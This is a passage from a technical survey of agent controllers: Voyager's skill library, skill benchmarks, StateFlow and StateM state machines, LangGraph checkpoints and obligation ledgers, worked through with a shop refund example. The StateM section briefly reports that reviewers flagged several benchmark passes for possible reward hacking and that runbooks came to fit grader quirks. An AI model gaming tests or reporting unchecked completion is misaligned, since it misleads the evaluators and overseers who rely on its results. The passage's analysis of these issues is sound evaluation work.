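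GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, so the size of the losses in the table probably doesn't carry over to current models. But better reasoning can't replace missing information. If the customer's bank has rejected the $140 payment and nobody has told the agent, it can't find out by reviewing its transcript, however carefully.

### How Voyager builds a skill library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials, craft tools and explore. GPT-4 controls the character by writing JavaScript programs. The controller repeats a four-stage cycle.

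1. Choosing a task. GPT-4 proposes the next task from the character's inventory, surroundings and health, and from the lists of completed and failed tasks. Its instructions are to discover as many diverse things as possible without attempting anything too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum.
2. Finding relevant skills. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of each stored program, and another model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. For a new task, the controller embeds a rough plan together with feedback from the game, and retrieves the five closest programs.
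3. Writing and repairing code. GPT-4 writes a program, which can call the retrieved ones, and the controller runs it. The next prompt includes any error from the code interpreter and any message from the game, such as "I cannot make an iron chestplate because I need: 7 more iron ingots".
4. Checking the result. A second GPT-4 call compares the character's state with the task and returns a verdict, with advice if the task failed. If the verdict is success, the controller stores the program. After four unsuccessful rounds it asks for a different task.

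In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft. The interpreter reported that there was no such item, and GPT-4 rewrote the program to make a wooden axe. Reflexion would need a failed attempt and a written lesson to make the same correction. Voyager also keeps the corrected program, so later tasks can build on it.

### The Minecraft comparison

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, a 2023 program that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them in a ReAct-style loop. Each agent had three trials. Voyager found 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the best of the others, and travelled 2.3 times as far. ReAct and Reflexion never collected more than five items in a trial.

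The game's tools come in levels, from wood up to diamond. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds each agent needed to reach each level, with the number of successful trials in brackets.

| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3) | 94 (3) | 135 (3) | never |
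| Voyager without its library | 7 (3) | 9 (3) | 29 (3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3) | 11 (3) | 21 (3) | 102 (1) |

The library accounts for little of Voyager's lead here. Without it, Voyager made wooden tools in 7 rounds, while AutoGPT took 92. ReAct and Reflexion were also at a disadvantage in the comparison because neither was designed for Minecraft, and their only task was to explore and get as many items as possible, while Voyager received a suitable task at every step.

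The library mattered more in a second test, in which the character started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to make four items it had no stored task for.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1) | 30 (1) | never | 30 (2) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2) | 30 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
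| Voyager | 19 (3) | 18 (3) | 21 (3) | 18 (3) |

The skill library cut the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half, and it also helped a different controller. ReAct and Reflexion never succeeded on any of the four tasks.

Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced six parts of the system and counted the items found. They plotted some results only as curves.

| Change | Effect on the number of different items found |
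|---|---|
| Tasks in random order | 93% fewer |
| Fixed, hand-written list of tasks leading to a diamond | Fewer (curve only) |
| No skill library | Levels off in the later stages (curve only) |
| No messages from the game | Fewer (curve only) |
| No error messages from the interpreter | Fewer (curve only) |
| No check of the result | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code instead of GPT-4 | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many |

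Among the changes with reported figures, randomizing the task order reduced performance the most, followed by using the weaker model and then removing the check. Choosing tasks and checking results are both control decisions that a builder could add to an agent without a skill library.

### Advice and code in the refund task

Suppose the shop discovers that it paid a refund twice, and the model writes the lesson "check for an existing refund first". In the next conversation the lesson is in the prompt, and a capable model will probably follow it. But the controller doesn't enforce the lesson, so it will still run a second refund if the model requests one.

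A Voyager-style agent would instead store a program from a successful run.

```
refund_item(order, item):
    stop unless the customer is verified
    if item.price > 100: ask the supervisor and wait for approval
    return pay(order.card, item.price)
```

This improves on advice in that the approval step comes before the payment whenever the agent uses the function. But if the agent can also call the payment tool directly, it can skip the function and its approval step.

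The function can pay a refund, but it doesn't check whether the shop still owes it. When the customer mentions the $140 again and the model calls the function, it will request approval and pay a second time. A programmer could prevent this by making the function look up earlier refunds, but it would then refuse a legitimate repeat after the first payment bounced, unless it also checked whether the money had arrived. The customer's decision to keep the kettle is harder to check because it appears only in the conversation, and the payment service has no record of it.

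### Wrong lessons and stale skills

A wrong lesson can do lasting damage because the model reads it before every new attempt. If a refund fails because the card has expired and the model concludes that refunds above $100 never work, the next few customers may not get their money. Reflexion keeps only the most recent lessons, which limits the damage but discards good lessons just as quickly.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) screen lessons before keeping them. After each episode, their agent extracts short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. It then has the model simulate the episode and keeps a fact only if it makes the model's next-step predictions more accurate. It drops a fact if the following episode contradicts it. The system earned higher total rewards than ReAct and Reflexion on ALFWorld and two small game worlds.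 It also plans several moves ahead, so not all of the gain comes from better lessons, although the facts appeared to contribute most in ablations. Holt and colleagues describe the filter as a heuristic rather than a causal test, because it checks each fact against the same episode the fact came from.

Code can be wrong too, and Voyager's check doesn't always catch it. The prompt for the check includes the character's final inventory, but not the starting inventory or what the program did. In one worked example in the prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the character killed a zombie, although it could be left over from an earlier fight. A similar check on the refund task would pass the run if it found a $140 refund on the order, even if a colleague had issued it last week. The check can also reject a successful run. Wang and colleagues report that it sometimes failed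 to accept spider string as evidence of a dead spider.

One of Voyager's published skills appears to contain a bug of this kind. The function `craftWoodenPlanks` looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if there isn't any. It then chooses the plank type based on the result of the first search, which is still empty if it had to mine a log, so the crafting step gets no valid item name. The function would work whenever the character already had a log, and one successful run in that situation would be enough to add it to the skill library.

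A skill can also become wrong after the controller stores it. If the shop lowers its approval limit from $100 to $50, the stored function will still request approval only above $100. Ding and colleagues call this *skill shadowing*, where an agent reuses a procedure without retesting it after the goal or environment has changed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that Voyager has no step for retiring skills. The survey also reports on Repo2Skill-Evo, a benchmark in which agents must update skills that new software releases have made obsolete. The best of six agents scored 69.7% on a measure that accounts for both missed and unnecessary updates.

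Retrieval adds another source of error. In 309 tests of Voyager's search, the right skill ranked first 80.2% of the time and in the top five 96.5% of the time. Selection gets harder as a library grows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents picked the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 78% of the time from 128 and 64% from 256. Sorting skills into a hierarchy delayed the decline. A shop's agent is most likely to confuse similar skills, such as "refund an item" and "refund an order".

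### Skill libraries in current agents

Current coding agents use a format that combines Reflexion's advice with Voyager's code. Each skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when it needs them.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect of such skills on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, software and natural science. Each task has a fixed set of automatic tests. Skills chosen by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness, and every combination improved. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models already know more of the procedures. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. In some of these,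 the skill prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by default.

Skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some used up effort writing them, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. *SoK* (2026) quotes earlier results in which the average loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depends on the models and tasks.

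SkillsBench does not quite test Voyager's method, because its agent writes skills before trying the task, while Voyager stores a program only after it has worked. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that skills written on the spot rarely helped with investment tasks, and suggests that they might be more useful if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many episodes.

Experiments with repeated improvement support that suggestion. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that revises skills automatically. On 83 SkillsBench tasks it reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote unaided. Human-written skills were well ahead in finance and cybersecurity. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a separate model to maintain the library. Its ALFWorld success rate was 61.2%, compared with 55.7% for the strongest earlier memory system using the same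 small model.

Skills can raise an agent's average success rate while making it fail many tasks it would otherwise complete. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Across all comparisons, skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. Only five of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit, and only three of those remained significant after correction for multiple testing, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

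Some of the 324 are probably due to chance, because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once. About 20% of outcomes changed when they added a library. In the coding tests by Liu and Han, 13% changed when the same agent ran again. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both the gains and the losses include many random flips. Random flips affect the net gain of 229 less.

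On a question about the difference in public-works spending between two years, the agent without skills found the right figures and answered 142. With a skill for navigating documents, it read 949 instead of 549 for the first year, subtracted correctly and answered 542. Of 81 losses on questions about financial documents, Tank and Nama attributed 59 to skills that led the agent to the wrong input, as in this example, and another 14 to descriptions of skills that the agent never opened. In one case, the agent gave the same wrong customs figure with all three libraries, apparently because two descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs".

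More skills don't necessarily help. *SkillsBench* tasks that came with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* reports that expanding the libraries to 202 skills cut the success rate by 21 points across 38 pairings of task and model in which every skill had originally helped. The researchers had picked those pairings because the skills worked well, so the drop might be smaller with a typical library.

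Stronger models seem to keep better libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex built a compact library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o accumulated more skills and used them less. Pruning a library also looks feasible. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) scored each skill's likely usefulness from its description and the task instructions, then split libraries at the median score. Agents solved more of the same tasks with the higher-scoring half.

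### Inspecting, versioning and testing

Skills are easier to govern than transcripts because they exist before the run. A shop can read `refund_item`, require a manager to approve any change to it and keep every old version. A Reflexion lesson is just as readable, but it has no automated test, and it disappears after a few more failures unless the shop logs it separately.

Version history matters most when agents edit their own skills. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how a series of reasonable edits can gradually skew a rule towards the latest case or overwrite advice that used to work. Its remedy is an edit log that links each rule to the runs that led to it, so the agent can check those runs before changing the rule. In the refund task, the log would link "check for an existing refund first" to the double payment that prompted it.

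Testing can go beyond Voyager's single successful run. The shop could run `refund_item` against a simulated payment service, with cases for a first refund, a completed one, a bounced one and a missing approval. It should also rerun tasks that the agent could already do. Anthropic's skill-writing tool, one of the three that Tank and Nama used, compares results with and without each draft skill and keeps the draft only if results improve. The libraries it produced still broke between 2 and 35 previously solved tasks each. Tank and Nama recommend testing an agent with no library, with descriptions only and with full skills. Because a description may affect an agent that never opens the skill, the log of a run should list the version of every description in the prompt.

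## Finite-state machines: results their designers reported

In a ReAct loop, the model has to work out from the transcript how far the task has progressed. Stored lessons and skills give it better material to work from, but it still has to make that judgement. A controller built as a finite-state machine keeps the current stage in a variable, and ordinary code sets the instructions for each stage and controls when to move on. StateFlow applied the idea to language-model agents in 2024, and StateM reported much higher scores with a looser version in August 2026. Each system's designers ran its tests.

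### How StateFlow works

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *StateFlow*, define a machine with six components, $\langle S, s_0, F, \delta, \Gamma, \Omega \rangle$.

- $S$ is a finite set of states. A run begins in the start state $s_0$ and ends in one of the final states $F \subseteq S$.
- $\Gamma$ is the set of possible messages, which can be prompts, model responses or tool results. $\Gamma^*$ is the set of all lists of messages, so the history of a run is one element of $\Gamma^*$.
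- $\Omega$ is a set of output functions. Each one, $\omega : \Gamma^* \to \Gamma$, reads the history and adds a message to it, for example by calling the model with the state's instructions or by running a tool.
- $\delta : S \times \Gamma^* \to S$ is the transition function, which picks the next state from the current one and the history.

```
history = [task]
state = start state
until state is final, or the transition limit is reached:
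    for each output function of this state:
        history = history + output(history)
    state = δ(state, history)
```

StateFlow's transition function $\delta$ can be a simple text match, such as checking whether the database's reply contains the word "Error", or another model call when the history is too varied for text matching. Unlike the transition function of a textbook finite-state machine, which reads only the current state and the next input symbol, $\delta$ can read the whole transcript.

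StateFlow runs a state's tools before it evaluates $\delta$, so its definition includes no way to block an action. If the refund agent paid $140 without approval, the machine could move to an error state, but only after the payment had gone through. A builder can put a check inside an output function or withhold the payment tool in certain states, but neither safeguard is part of the machine as defined.

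### The SQL machine

Wu and colleagues explain their method using InterCode SQL, a benchmark of 1,034 questions that the agent answers by querying a database, with at most ten rounds of interaction. They noticed that the worked examples in the benchmark's ReAct prompt began with a guessed query, which failed. In one example, which asks for the name and grade of every high schooler, the agent queries a table called `high_schoolers`, gets an error because no such table exists, and only then looks up the real name, `highschooler`. Their state machine has the agent look up the table names before it writes a query.

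| State | What happens | Where the run goes next |
|---|---|---|
| Init | Code lists the tables in the database | Observe |
| Observe | The model inspects the columns of a relevant table | Solve |
| Solve | The model writes a query | Verify if the query runs, or Solve again if the model inspected another table |
| Verify | The model checks whether the output answers the question exactly, then submits or revises | End after submission, otherwise as for Solve |
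| Error | The model reads the error message, then corrects the query or inspects a table | As for Solve |
| End | The run stops | |

A failed command in the Observe, Solve, Verify or Error state leads to the Error state. In each state, the model receives instructions and short examples for that step only. It still writes a thought before each action, as in ReAct.

| Method | GPT-3.5, solved (%) | GPT-3.5, cost ($) | GPT-4, solved (%) | GPT-4, cost ($) |
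|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first, then execute | 47.7 | 2.38 | 56.2 | 44.70 |
| ReAct | 50.7 | 17.70 | 60.2 | 147.00 |
| ReAct with refined examples | 57.7 | 18.10 | 57.9 | 141.00 |
| StateFlow | 63.7 | 3.82 | 69.3 | 36.00 |

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are now useful only for comparing rows. The most informative row is the refined ReAct prompt, for which Wu and colleagues rewrote the worked examples so that they, too, began by listing the tables. With GPT-3.5, this accounted for seven of StateFlow's thirteen points over ReAct, so about half the gain came from a better order of work that a prompt could also convey. With GPT-4, the same rewrite lowered the score by two points, and StateFlow led both prompts by more than nine. StateFlow's advantage was largest on the hardest questions, where it solved 36.7% with GPT-3.5, compared with 19.9% for the refined prompt.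 The refined prompt did slightly better on medium questions.

Most of StateFlow's cost saving comes from its shorter prompts rather than from the states themselves. The ReAct prompt contained four complete worked transcripts and ran to 2,043 tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. StateFlow's longest instruction had 400. Both methods took between five and six turns per question, but ReAct sent its long prompt again on every turn, so its input averaged 16,456 tokens per question, compared with 3,128 for StateFlow. A ReAct agent with a 400-token prompt would also have been cheap. Splitting the instructions by state does make short prompts easier to write, because each has to cover only one step.

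Removing one state at a time gives a better idea of what the machine contributed. With GPT-3.5, success fell from 63.7% to 57.8% without Observe, to 58.8% without Error and to 62.3% without Verify. Without Observe, the share of commands that failed rose from 6.8% to 17.0%, although the Solve instructions still told the model to inspect tables when necessary. Removing Verify made the least difference. The Solve instructions in that version told the model to submit when it had finished, so it could still read a query's output before submitting.

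### StateFlow in the household games

For ALFWorld, Wu and colleagues wrote a machine with states such as Plan, Pick, Process (heat, cool or clean) and Put. The controller leaves Pick only when the simulator's reply contains "You pick up" followed by the name of the right object, which confirms that the agent has it. A model call at the start of the game supplies that name, and if the call gets it wrong, the controller stays in Pick until the agent picks up the wrong object.

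With GPT-3.5, StateFlow averaged a success rate of 83.3% over three attempts at the 134 games, compared with 55.5% for ReAct, at less than half the cost. Of 21 failures classified from one attempt, 15 ended in the Pick state, where the model hallucinated the object's location, took the wrong object or went back and forth between two locations. The state machine kept the agent at the right stage in these games but didn't help it find the object.

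A state machine controls a single attempt and Reflexion carries lessons between attempts, so a builder can use both. Over six attempts with Reflexion, StateFlow's success rate rose from 84.3% to 94.8% at a total cost of $8.60, while ReAct's rose from 55.2% to 74.6% at a cost of $27.90. As in Reflexion's own test, each success rate counts every game solved up to that attempt.

### LangGraph

Programmers who want a state machine today rarely write the loop themselves. LangGraph, a library from LangChain, is a common choice, and the announcement *LangGraph 1.0 is now generally available* names Uber, LinkedIn and Klarna among its users. LangChain's *Graph API* describes three parts. The *state* is a set of named fields that all steps share. *Nodes* are functions that read the state, do some work (often a model call) and return updates. *Edges* determine which node runs next, which is either fixed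 or chosen by a function based on the state.

LangGraph is more general than a flat state machine. Several nodes can run at once, so a program needn't have a single current state, and its shared fields can hold whatever the programmer declares, including a list of refunds. The programmer must still decide which fields to keep and which payments to refuse, and a LangGraph agent can perform worse than a single well-written prompt, as a later section describes.

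LangGraph can save a checkpoint after each round of nodes, so a run can wait days for a supervisor and then resume. It doesn't save checkpoints partway through a node. If a node pays the $140 and then pauses for an answer, resuming reruns the node from its first line, and the customer gets another $140. LangChain warns that actions before a pause will run again and recommends idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request. A programmer could also put the payment in its own node, but a crash between the payment and the checkpoint would still cause a second payment unless the payment service recognised the repeated request.

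### StateM: checked exits from coarse phases

A machine like the SQL one prescribes nearly every step, which suits a task with a known procedure. *StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to control coding agents on long and varied jobs with less rigid scripting. Its states are phases such as plan, execute, review and hand over. Within a phase, the agent works as it would in an ordinary loop. The controller intervenes when the agent tries to move to another phase.

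A *runbook*, a text file that people and agents can both read and edit, defines the machine as

$$\mathcal{B} = (S, s_0, S_T, E, \Phi)$$

where $S_T$ contains the final states, $E \subseteq S \times S$ lists the permitted moves and $\Phi(s)$ holds everything specific to state $s$: its instructions, its entry and exit routines and the checks for leaving it. The agent operates the machine from the command line, with commands to see its current phase and request a new one. When it requests a move, StateM takes six steps.

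1. Confirm that the runbook permits the move.
2. Run the checks for leaving the current phase.
3. Save progress.
4. Evaluate any guard on this particular move.
5. Record the new phase and log the change.
6. Show the agent the new phase's instructions.

If a required check fails, the agent stays in its current phase and can see which condition it hasn't met. A runbook can also send the agent to a repair phase after a failed test. If the agent tries to end the run early, a *stop hook* returns the unmet conditions with a request to continue. This could catch the missing confirmation email in the refund task if the runbook listed the email as a condition.

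StateM's checks differ greatly in strength. It can run a command and read the result, consult a person or another model, or have the agent tick a checklist. Qin and colleagues say that a ticked checklist is only the agent's own statement. In their published example of a coding runbook, code evaluates one exit condition, that a progress file exists and isn't empty. A person approves the plan, and the other exits depend on the agent ticking items such as "Tests or verification were run".

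In one of their test tasks, the agent had to set up a server to which a user could send code and then see the result on a web page. GPT-5.5 could configure each part but failed all five trials in the published baseline because it didn't leave the whole system working. The runbook required a stronger check. Before the agent could leave verification, it had to act as a user by copying the code, changing it, sending it back and fetching the page. With that condition, GPT-5.5 passed all five trials.

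### StateM's scores and how its designers got them

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Qin and colleagues ran each task five times, for 445 trials. They developed the runbook with GPT-5.5, then applied it unchanged to other models.

| Model and runbook | Without StateM (%) | With StateM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, runbook developed on this model | 83.1 | 92.1 |
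| GPT-5.6 Sol, same runbook | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, same runbook | 76.7 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same runbook | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, adapted runbook | 82.7 | 88.1 |

The 95.3% is a raw score, 424 passes out of 445 trials. Reviewers of the submission flagged nine passing trials for possible reward hacking, which Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* defines as exploiting a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability the task was meant to test. Qin and colleagues agree that four of the nine shouldn't count, which lowers the score to 94.4%. Excluding all nine lowers it to 93.3%. Both figures are well above 87.4%, the best score on the official leaderboard, Harbor Hub's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), in early September. The StateM submission was still awaiting acceptance in August and is not among the leaderboard entries that Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench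 2.1* lists by name.

Qin and colleagues took the three GPT models' scores without StateM from published results rather than rerunning them, and the GPT-5.5 baseline used an older version of the Codex agent than their GPT-5.6 Sol run. The GPT-5.6 Sol baseline is at least plausible, since Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 85.8% for the model on a different harness. They measured scores both with and without StateM only for DeepSeek, and the unchanged runbook didn't improve its score. The score rose only after they spent another $37 adapting the runbook to that model's failures.

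Qin and colleagues made that adaptation, like the original development, using the same tasks on which they then reported scores. They ran the agent, looked at what failed, wrote a new check or instruction and ran it again. They ruled out reading hidden tests or published solutions, and writing rules that recognise a task by its name. Because they froze the runbook before the GPT-5.6 tests, the results show that it transferred from one model to a closely related one, but not that it would help on tasks that weren't used to develop it.

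The designers also report that the benchmark's conventions got into the runbook anyway. In some tasks on inserting DNA, more than one position is correct, but the automatic grader accepts only the leftmost, which the task description doesn't mention. After enough failures, the runbook can end up following this convention even though no one has read the grader's code. Some video tasks didn't specify the required precision, and the model maintaining the runbook added default values in response to the benchmark's feedback. A shop that refined its refund rules until they passed a test suite could likewise end up with rules that fit the suite's oddities.

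Qin and colleagues ran a cleaner test on BusinessBench, which covers office and software work such as approving budgets or updating shop inventories. They wrote a runbook for each of six task families, refined it on one set of tasks and froze it before running GPT-5.6 Luna on a separate set. The score rose from 86.07% to 91.71% on the tasks used for refinement. On the separate set, the average across families rose from 84.67% to 85.22%, about a tenth as much. Each task ran only once in each condition, so this half-point gain could easily be chance.

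The six families differed widely around their average gain of 0.55 points. Budget approval and machine operation, where the work has firm rules and a definite end, gained 10.04 points on average on the untouched tasks, so the other four families must have lost about 4.2 points on average. Qin and colleagues singled out these two families after seeing the results, so the ten-point gain needs confirming. Their explanation for the losses is reasonable: the code-editing runbook kept the agent busy with compatibility reviews while it neglected changes the task explicitly asked for, and the first inventory runbook had plenty of procedure but lacked the rules that keep several systems consistent.

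### Several refunds and one current state

A flat machine suits the refund task when there is only one item. Suppose the states are Identify, Find order, Approve, Pay, Confirm and End, and the controller offers the payment tool only in Pay. The agent can't pay before the supervisor answers, because Pay comes after Approve. A reference number from the payment service moves the machine to Confirm, where there is no payment tool, so a remark about the $140 can't lead to a second payment. The machine reaches End only after the email is sent.

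This arrangement fails with the kettle, because the agent may still have to refund it after refunding the headphones. The programmer therefore adds a transition back to Pay, but that state doesn't specify which item to refund. If the customer mentions the $140 while the machine is in Pay, the agent can use the tool to refund the headphones again. Removing the transition would prevent this, but a customer who does want the kettle refund couldn't get it. The machine doesn't record the cancellation either, since its state at Confirm is the same whether the shop refunded the kettle or the customer kept it.

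StateFlow's $\delta$ can read the history, so it could search the transcript for earlier payments. The transcript would then be the record of what the shop owes, and the state variable would add no information about those debts.

A stricter solution is to give every combination its own state, such as "headphones paid, kettle cancelled". With the four statuses that Zhang and colleagues use (to do, blocked, done and cancelled), two items need $4^2 = 16$ states. In general, $n$ independent items with $k$ statuses need $k^n$, so five items need

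$$4^5 = 1{,}024$$

and ten need more than a million. The transitions multiply as well. Say that each item has four possible moves: from blocked to to-do, from to-do to done, and from either of those to cancelled. Each move of one item can happen under any of the $4^4 = 256$ combinations of the other four, which makes $5 \times 4 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ transitions for someone to write and check. A table with five rows and a status column holds the same information, and the four moves need defining only once. Ledgers, the subject of the next section, take this route.

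The figure of 1,024 assumes that any combination can occur. If the agent always settled the items in a fixed order, most combinations would never arise. But customers don't keep to an order, and a change of mind about the second item caused the trouble here.

StateFlow may have the same difficulty. It succeeded in 62.7% of household games that require two objects, compared with 79% to 93% for the other types. When Wu and colleagues split the machine into finer states, overall success rose from 83.3% to 88.8%, but success in two-object games fell to 58.8%. The drop is only two runs out of 51, and these games are longer and were hard for ReAct too, so the evidence is weak. They saw something similar in tests on Bash, a command language. Some of those tasks combine two requests, such as finding information and changing a file, and many failed runs had done part of the task. They suggested building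 separate states for each request.

Qin and colleagues ended up with a per-item record. For tasks with several required effects, their BusinessBench runbooks have the agent list the effects in advance, carry them out and then read the systems again to confirm that each happened exactly once. The list tracks what is left to do, while the phase indicates roughly where the work stands.

### Nested machines

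Nesting lets a state contain another machine. The outer machine for refunds might run from Identify to Find order, Settle items, Confirm and End. Inside Settle items, each item gets a copy of a small machine with the four statuses. Five copies have 20 states in total, compared with 1,024 in the flat version, and the outer machine can stay in Settle items until every copy is done or cancelled. In LangGraph, a node can contain a smaller graph whose steps can pass control back to the outer one, and a feature called Send runs the same node once per item when the number of items isn't known in advance.

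Desktop agents use layers of this kind. *Agentic Lybic* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's state by the status of the whole task, the status of a subtask, the outcome of an action and what the controller is doing. These have five, five, four and six possible settings, so defining 20 settings covers up to 600 combinations. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary program structure for the same purpose. Functions call other functions, a loop goes through the items, and the code calls the model only to answer specific questions. A loop over five refunds will then visit each one once, which no prompt can guarantee.

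Nesting is a partial remedy. A loop that has already dealt with the kettle won't return to it when the customer changes their mind, unless the programmer allowed for that. A cancellation can arrive while the item's own machine is waiting for the supervisor, so every inner state needs an exit for messages about the whole item. A matcher still has to link "the $140" to the headphones before the right machine can respond. If the controller keeps one small machine per item and a list of their states, that list already holds most of what a ledger would.

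### The limits of designers' own tests

Designers' tests can show that a system works on the tasks they tried, and StateFlow's ablations also trace part of the gain to particular states. But neither StateFlow nor StateM isolates the effect of the state machine. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure the runtime and the runbook's contents together. A runbook contains a good deal of advice on how to do the work, and no one has tested how GPT-5.5 would score with that advice in its prompt but no enforced transitions.

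Comparisons with leaderboard entries are even harder to interpret. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, Qi and colleagues report 86.8% for their agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the public leaderboard listed the same model at 72.1%. The two set-ups may differ in much besides what controls the loop. On an earlier OSWorld leaderboard, Guo and colleagues' system scored 57.07% and the next-best system 56.39%, a difference of two or three tasks out of 361, and the two systems used different combinations of models. Expert preferences are also hard to attribute to the state machine alone. In Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami's *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), photonics specialists preferred a state-machine assistant to two alternatives in a blind comparison. But the assistant also had its own literature database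 and a citation checker, either of which could explain the preference.

Speed can also explain score differences between harnesses. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.5 at 83.2% in Codex and 78.0% in Terminus 2, another harness for the same tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching between these two with the model fixed could lower accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so the slower harness had been running out of time. StateM's adapted DeepSeek agent failed one programming task in all five trials under the standard time limit and passed three of five with a longer one. A controller can use time by adding checks or save it by preventing wasted steps, so a score under a time limit reflects both this effect and any improvement in the agent's decisions.

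The main figures in all these tests are success rates, which don't show how many state-decidable failures, such as double payments, occurred. A state machine ought to help most with those failures, but finding out whether it does would require counting them separately.

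## How typed obligations and guarded transitions work, and what can be proved about them

A controller that tracks obligations gives each piece of work its own table row with a status, so the two refunds don't have to share one current state. Code checks a guard before a row changes status and before a tool runs.

### The obligation record

Systems differ in the fields they keep. This table combines the common ones and fills them in for the headphone refund.

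| Field | What it holds | Headphone refund |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A name for this one piece of work | R1 |
| Type | The declared kind of work | Refund |
| Scope | What the work covers | Headphones, $140, the card that paid for them |
| Responsible party | Who must do it, and for whom | The agent, for the customer |
| Activation condition | What must hold before work can start | Customer verified, order found, supervisor's approval given |
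| Deadline | The latest time for finishing | Two days after the request |
| Discharge condition | What counts as done | The payment service confirms $140 to that card |
| Evidence | Receipts showing that the condition holds | The reference number |

If the first payment bounces, the shop may owe a second $140 for the same item on the same card, and only the identifier and the receipts distinguish the two payments.

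A programmer defines an obligation type, such as a refund, once and reuses it for every obligation of that kind. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), an experiment on promises in group chats, uses eight types. Each specifies the promised tool call, its arguments and the tool that can check a related factual claim.

The record also names the person the agent owes the work to, because that person can cancel it. The customer can cancel the kettle refund, but a colleague can't cancel it by writing that the customer seems happy with the kettle. For this reason, the chat experiment includes direct, implied and relayed cancellations.

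### How an obligation changes status

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | On record, but not yet possible to start | The agent hasn't verified the customer |
| Blocked | Waiting for a named condition | The supervisor hasn't answered |
| Ready | The agent may act | The supervisor has approved $140 |
| Submitted | The agent has acted, and the result needs checking | The payment request has gone out |
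| Accepted | The evidence meets the discharge condition | The reference number matches R1 |
| Rejected | The evidence shows failure | The payment service declined the card |
| Cancelled or replaced | Nobody is owed this work any more | The customer keeps the kettle |

The first six names come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who track work across teams of agents in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation–Obligation Coupling*. They also use the statuses "closed" for finished execution and "invalid" for unusable work. They handle cancelled and duplicate work by attaching evidence that the work no longer counts.

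The agent can move R1 to "submitted" by acting, but only a check of the receipt can move it to "accepted". A to-do list in a prompt has no equivalent of "submitted". *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a rule like the receipt check, under which work counts as discharged only when the delegating party has verified the evidence. Weak evidence leaves the work unfinished but doesn't by itself prove a violation, so if the payment service replies "processing", R1 stays "submitted".

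Obligations can depend on one another. *Eureka* (2026), a system for scientific research, stores them as a graph. Each node holds a goal, its prerequisites, the stored data it reads and writes, and a test for accepting the result. The agent can work on any unfinished obligation whose prerequisites have all passed their tests.

### The control cycle

```
ledger = obligations from the customer's request
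repeat:
    apply new messages: add, cancel or replace obligations
    proposal = model(conversation, ledger)
    if proposal is "finish":
        if no required obligation is unresolved: stop
        otherwise: list what is outstanding, and continue
    if the guard for this proposal fails:
        return the reason, and continue
    mark the obligation as submitted
    receipt = run(proposal)
    mark it accepted or rejected if the receipt settles the matter
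    update any obligation that was waiting for this one
```

The guards and the ledger belong to the procedure $U$, and the check on "finish" is the procedure $T$. The model still chooses what to propose, as in a ReAct loop.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into guards. When a guard refuses an action, it returns an error that names the rule behind the refusal, so the agent can change its plan. Each approval covers one attempt, so the agent needs a new approval to retry a failed payment.

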